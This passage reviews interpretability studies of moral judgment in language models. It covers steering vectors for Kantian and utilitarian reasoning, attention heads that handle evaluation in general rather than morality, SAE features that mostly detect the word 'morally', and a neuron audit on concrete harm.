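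Steering toward one target can weaken another even when their vectors barely overlap. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, built separate vectors for acknowledging a person's feelings, interpreting the situation and asking questions about it. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering toward questions raised the score for questions by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by 0.23, although the two vectors were almost at right angles (cosine 0.08). Ha and colleagues suggest that the questions replaced sympathetic phrases in the answer. Kantian and utilitarian reasons could compete for space in the same way, though that would make their vectors look more specific.

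Abootorabi and colleagues studied 20 human values, which come closer to being abstract targets with little overlap. They contrasted each value with neutral answers and subtracted the mean over all values before comparing the vectors. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model, the average cosine similarity between vectors from contrastive activation addition was about 0.39 higher for closely related values than for values from opposed groups. Steering toward one value also tended to help related values more than opposed ones. Abstract values can thus have distinct vectors with different effects.

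This is not quite evidence that the values would pass Xu and Sun's test, because Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted each vector's average effect on all the values and each value's average gain from all the vectors before looking for a pattern. This removes the general effect that a competing-target test is meant to expose, so a vector that "suppresses" an opposed value may just raise it less than average. The uncorrected effects for pairs of opposed values would show whether the vectors also work without this adjustment.

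The economic and legal perspectives would be another good test because they are abstract but not moral, and they share a large component with each other and with the ethical theories. If their vectors were also interchangeable, the problem would lie in asking for a perspective rather than in moral content. The evidence so far favours overlap over abstractness as the main reason the theory vectors fail, but no study has varied the two separately.

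### Evaluators, dilemmas and models

The Kantian score is the weakest part of the study. Xu and Sun had two evaluator models from different families score the same 720 answers per model. The evaluators' utilitarian scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.68, but their Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34. One evaluator also gave lower Kantian scores than the other, by 0.26 to 0.39 on average.

Despite this disagreement, the two evaluators agreed on which side of the margin each prompt and vector fell whenever both scored it. The main evaluator also passed several checks with altered answers. It gave no credit for merely naming a theory or for a Kantian argument that Xu and Sun had reversed. But prompts produce differences so obvious that even a crude score would detect them. Both evaluators could miss a subtle shift toward Kantian reasoning, and no human readers checked the scores.

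The study also covers only three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two theories and 32 dilemmas in English, which is too small a sample to show that ethical theories are inseparable in general. Theories with less in common might have a larger theory-specific component, and larger models might represent the choice between them differently. The main result is still quite stable for a study of this size, since it held separately on each of the three sets of dilemmas.

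The scores also cover only the reasons an answer gives, not how the verdict changes when the theories conflict. In dilemmas like the teacher's, both theories recommend the same action. If a Kantian vector made a model refuse to tell a life-saving lie but left its explanation as vague as before, the vector would get almost no credit on this test.

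## Moral content, general evaluation and the word "morally"

Xu and Sun found that a Kantian vector consists mostly of a general request to apply some framework. A direction for moral judgment as a whole could have a similar flaw if researchers find it by contrasting moral prompts with neutral ones. It may represent the evaluation of anything as good or bad, or only the word "morally" in the prompt. A November 2026 study of 14 models distinguished between these possibilities. The attention heads behind moral verdicts contributed about equally to verdicts about manners, prudence and other non-moral standards, and most SAE features that had seemed to represent morality responded to the word "morally". The models represented which matters were moral, but this had little effect on their verdicts.

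### Steering with neutral prompts as the control

In an earlier study, *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, Liga and Yu (2025) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct between permissive and restrictive verdicts. They used 284 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". For each pair, they took the difference between the activations at the last token and added it back at ten layers. They measured how far this shifted the model's preference between words like "acceptable" and words like "wrong".

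Their controls were neutral prompts about the weather, mathematics and geography. They steered these too, and set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting shifts. At the best strength, 20.1% of the moral pairs passed the threshold in the expected direction, and the text that followed the neutral prompts never changed.

The 20.1% is hard to interpret because Liga and Yu got it at a strength of 1.2 but set the threshold at strengths up to 1.0. At 1.0, only 3.5% of the moral pairs passed. The unchanged text is also weak evidence of specificity, since a model will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" even if steering has made that answer somewhat less likely.

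Changing individual neurons seemed to have a much clearer effect. Nudging five in each of two late layers moved the preference as intended in all 284 pairs. But Liga and Yu had first tested each neuron and reversed any nudge that worked in the wrong direction, so randomly chosen neurons might also have produced a strong result. They list random controls as a next step.

A larger problem is that the moral prompts differ from the neutral ones in three ways. "Lying to save lives is morally" is about a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". "The weather today is" has none of these properties. A neuron that responded to judgments of any kind, or only to the word "morally", would be inactive on the weather prompt and could be mistaken for a moral neuron.

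### Pairs that vary one property at a time

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) built a set of pairs to separate these properties. Each pair contains a better and a worse version of a short phrase, and the two versions differ in one to three tokens.

| Kind of pair | Example, better version first | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting or mocking a crying child | 80 |
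| Prudential | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetic | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Epistemic | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic | 24 |
| Descriptive | The harvest after steady rain or severe drought | 40 |

The prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic pairs also involve judging what someone did, but by a nonmoral norm. The descriptive pairs involve no judgment of conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 candidate pairs, and 227 were kept based on their ratings. The annotators rated how far the difference within each pair was a moral matter, on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

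Every pair appears once before "is morally" and once before "is". Each prompt starts with two fixed sentences, which call a sunny day good and a flat tire bad, so that the model tends to continue with an evaluative word even without "morally". The score for a phrase is the total probability of 14 positive words minus that of 14 negative words. The model's preference on a pair is the score of the better version minus the score of the worse one.

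A component for moral content should matter more on moral pairs than on other pairs, whether or not the cue word "morally" is present. A component for general evaluation should matter on all pairs, and a detector of "morally" should matter only when that word is present. Liga and colleagues wrote down their main tests, and how they would interpret each outcome, before running any model on the new pairs.

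### Heads for evaluation in general

The study covers Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Liga and colleagues used activation patching to find the attention heads that influence a verdict. This method copies part of the model's activity from one run into another. They ran the model on the phrase about mocking a child and replaced one head's output with its output from the phrase about comforting the child. If the verdict becomes more favourable, that head carries some of the difference between the two phrases.

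They had first searched for such heads with an older set of moral pairs and descriptive controls with different endings and answer words. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs than on the controls, and the average effect was 2.25 times as large. But when they compared the moral pairs with pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", the ratio fell to 1.03, so the apparent specialisation of almost every head had come from the choice of controls.

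For the new pairs, they therefore divided each head's effect by the total over all heads. If one head has an effect of 0.02 on a pair and all heads together have 0.40, the first head's share is 5%. In each model, they took the ten heads that had stood out most in the earlier search and compared their combined share on moral pairs with their combined share on pairs about other norms.

With the cue word "morally", the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07), and without it the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The heads contributed about equally to both kinds of judgment, and slightly less to the moral ones when the cue word was absent. This is strong evidence against a moral circuit in these heads, because choosing them on moral pairs should have raised the ratio. The heads also don't just detect the cue word, since without it their share was still four to five times that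 of ten random heads.

The ratio rose to 1.12 when the prompt kept "morally" but dropped the two opening sentences. It was 1.08 when "socially" replaced "morally", so most of this small preference for moral pairs doesn't depend on a moral word.

The heads' role extends beyond judgments of conduct. Their share was about a fifth larger on pairs about other norms than on the descriptive pairs, but the descriptive pairs were all about things rather than people. Liga and colleagues therefore added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. The heads had the same share on these as on pairs about other norms when the cue word was absent, though about half of the difference remained when it was present. "General evaluation circuit" is therefore a better name than "moral circuit", and the result fits the shared endorsement subspace that Xu, Rusnak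 and Kaplan describe.

### What removing the heads costs

Patching shows that a head can change a verdict, but not that the verdict depends on that head. Liga and colleagues therefore replaced the output of each of the ten heads with its average over all prompts. With the cue word, this removed a median of 23% of the preference on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. Without the cue word, it removed 18% and 21%. Replacing the output of ten random heads removed about 1% on average.

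The heads also mattered for text other than the study's own pairs. The researchers drew 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, half of them acceptable, such as training a large dog to shake hands. Removing the heads reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by a median of 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. The ranking of the scenarios changed less. In the prompt with "morally", the chance that a random acceptable scenario scored above a random unacceptable one fell from 90% to 86%. Because all the scenarios concern morality, the test doesn't show whether the heads are specific to it.

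Part of the heads' function may be to put a verdict into words like "good" and "wrong". In another test, the model chose between two versions labelled A and B, with no evaluative word in the prompt or the answer. Removing the heads still reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24%. But only six of the 14 models lost more of the preference this way than from removing any of 20 random sets of heads, compared with ten when the prompt ended in "morally".

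Most of the preference survived the removal, so something specific to morality could exist elsewhere in the models. Equal shares also don't prove that a head performs the same computation on both kinds of pair, and Liga and colleagues say they can't yet tell what the heads compute.

### Features that detect the cue word

The researchers also had 14 SAEs, trained on the hidden states or other activations of seven of the models. In each SAE, they had found 37 to 222 features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. On the new pairs, these features were 70% to 99% as active on phrases like "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on moral phrases. Without "morally", their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its former value.

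The table shows how prompt wording changed their activation on moral pairs. The figures are medians over the ten SAEs from layer 7 or deeper.

| Wording | Activation relative to "is morally" |
|---|---|
| Ends in "is ethically" | 79% |
| Ends in "is socially" | 50% |
| Ends in "is logically" | 31% |
| Starts with "Morally speaking", ends in "is" | 18% |
| Ends in "is", no cue word | 16% |

The features depend mostly on the last word of the prompt, where the researchers measured them. Moving "morally" to the start of the sentence has almost the same effect as deleting it. The apparent difference in moral content was largely a difference in wording, as with the keywords in Shi's questions.

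Liga and colleagues found better features when they compared moral pairs with pairs about other norms in the same sentence. The sets of features were smaller, and in 11 of the 14 SAEs they were only 9% to 40% as active on descriptive pairs as on moral ones. Yu and colleagues similarly contrast moral foundations with social norms.

Even so, removing these smaller sets had no measurable effect on the verdicts in 13 of the SAEs. The researchers then used half of the new pairs to select features and the other half to test the effect of removing them. Without the cue word, removing the features lowered the preference on moral pairs by 5% to 10% in four of the ten SAEs they tested, and had less effect on the other pairs.

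SAEs may be poor tools for this question. When the prompt contained "morally", 13 of the 14 SAEs reproduced the difference between the two versions of a pair less accurately than a prediction of no difference would have. The features therefore provide little evidence of what the models themselves lack.

### The moral category

The models can identify which standard applies. Liga and colleagues gave each model five example sentences and then a phrase followed by "is a matter of". They compared the probabilities the model assigned to words for the five standards, such as "ethics", "safety" and "manners". The most probable standard matched the annotators' choice for 81% to 92% of the prompts, depending on the model, compared with 20% for guessing. Without the examples, accuracy was 54% to 76%.

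To see whether a model also represents the category when the prompt doesn't call for it, they fitted a Jacobian lens for the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. The lens estimates the model's likely next word from a middle layer by treating the remaining layers as a fixed linear map. On prompts that ended in just "is", the estimated probability of moral words ranked moral pairs above pairs about other norms 95% to 99% of the time at the best layer.

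The lens also provides a direction for the category. This direction raises moral words relative to words for the other standards. In seven of the eight models, removing it at the last token, or swapping it for the direction of the safety words, lowered the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11%. The other preferences fell less or not at all. The direction comes from vocabulary rather than the study's pairs, so the researchers can't have fitted it to them. When the prompt included "morally", though, the drop was specific to moral pairs in only one model.

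The category might still be just a topic, since moral phrases mention theft and cruelty more often than phrases about hedges do. To check this, Liga and colleagues wrote 35 "twins" that describe the same situation but change who bears the consequence. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly imprudent. A classifier trained on the main pairs gave the moral twin the higher moral score in about 90% of cases. Topic can't explain this result, but a detector of references to other people would also do well on this test.

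Some components that looked moral failed the same check. In four Llama models, removing a few hundred neurons chosen because they responded differently to moral pairs had lowered the moral preference by 5% to 9%, but on the twins it lowered both preferences by similar amounts. Those neurons seem to respond to the situation more than to the moral standard.

### Adding evaluation and adding the category

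Liga and colleagues also steered all 14 models with two directions, each a difference between average hidden states. The *evaluation direction* is the average for the better versions minus the average for the worse ones, across moral pairs and pairs about other norms. The *category direction* is the average for moral phrases minus the average for phrases about other norms. They computed both directions on half of the pairs, then steered on the other half by adding them three quarters of the way through the layers.

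In every model, adding the evaluation direction once, without rescaling it, raised the scores of both versions of a pair by 40% to 240% of the gap between them. This held for moral, other normative and descriptive pairs. For example, a model steered this way rates both comforting a child and mocking one more favorably.

An evaluation direction built from moral pairs alone is very similar to one built from other norms, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.94. If the two are equally long, their shared component makes up 86% to 97% of the squared length, by the formula (1 + c)/2. Kantian and utilitarian vectors share about as much. A researcher who built the moral direction and tested it only on moral questions would see a strong effect and could easily mistake general approval for moral approval.

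The category direction raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points when the prompt ended in "is a matter of". In prompts that called for a verdict without the cue word, it lowered all 14 models' scores for moral, other normative and descriptive phrases. The drop ranged from 5% to 51% of the gap and was not consistently larger for moral phrases. Liga and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to the negative tone of moral content in their pairs. A test limited to moral questions would make the effect look like stricter moral judgment, because it would miss that the vector also lowers the model's evaluation of something like a good harvest.

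### Why a readable category can matter little

Comforting a child and mocking a child are both moral matters, so a model can't use that category to determine which of the two is better. The category can only strengthen or weaken the model's preference.

Suppose a hidden state contains a value e, which is 1 for the better version and −1 for the worse, and a value m, which is 1 for moral phrases and 0 for others. Later layers compute the verdict as

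verdict = e(1 + 0.05m)

The preference is then 2.1 on moral pairs and 2 on the rest. A linear probe can read m perfectly, but removing m lowers the moral preference by less than 5%. If the later layers also subtracted 0.3m from every verdict, both versions of a moral pair would score lower and the preference would stay the same. This would fit the findings that removing the category has a small effect and adding it lowers approval in general.

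Information can also be readable from the components that produce a verdict without being specific to them. Without the cue word, a classifier could identify the standard from the combined output of the ten evaluation heads with a median accuracy of 83%, the same as for ten random heads.

The measured drop of 2% to 11% could be too low, because Liga and colleagues removed the direction only at the last token of one layer at a time, so later layers could recover the category from earlier tokens. It could also be too high, because they measured the preference in probabilities, and a change of tone alone can shrink a difference in probabilities. For example, if the probabilities of approval for the two versions are 88% and 27%, raising the log-odds of both by 0.2 gives 90% and 31%. The difference in probability shrinks by about 3.5%, although the difference in log-odds stays the same. Repeating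 the test in log-odds, which the researchers used for several other prompts, would show how much of the drop comes from tone.

### A conjecture about concrete harm

The exploratory audit *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* suggests another reason why moral words are a poor guide to moral processing. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) conjecture that ethics-related neurons become prominent when the model faces a concrete choice about harm to identifiable people, rather than when the prompt contains moral vocabulary.

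They recorded the model's activity on 54 moral prompts with Transluce, a platform that attaches an AI-written description to each neuron. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word from a fixed list, apart from some exceptions they had checked by hand. These neurons made up about 5% of the total in every group of prompts, but their ranking by activation varied. The highest-ranked ethics-related neuron had a median rank of 3 in 31 variants of the trolley problem and 9 in the two more varied groups. When the prompt asked the model to rank the five moral foundations, a task full of moral vocabulary, the highest-ranked one was only 78th.

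The pattern has exceptions. An ethics-related neuron appeared at rank 2 for a question about America's role in the world, but none appeared before rank 37 for a scenario about implanting false memories in a dying child. The type of task may also matter, since ranking moral theories partly involves ordering and numbers.

The word list partly determines the result because it includes "harm" and "safety", so a neuron that responds to danger counts as ethics-related. The trolley result also depends heavily on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people. If that neuron isn't counted as ethics-related, the median rank changes from 3 in both sets of trolley prompts to 6 in one and 7 in the other.

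The audit can't rule out moral vocabulary as the cause either. The platform reports each neuron's strongest qualifying activation over the whole conversation, including the model's answer. An answer to a trolley problem often discusses utilitarianism, and the neurons could be responding to that. Dasdan and colleagues also kept only one answer per prompt and didn't intervene on any neuron, so they present the idea as a hypothesis. A direct test would describe the same harm with and without moral words, do the same for harmless events, and measure the neurons' activations before the model starts to answer.
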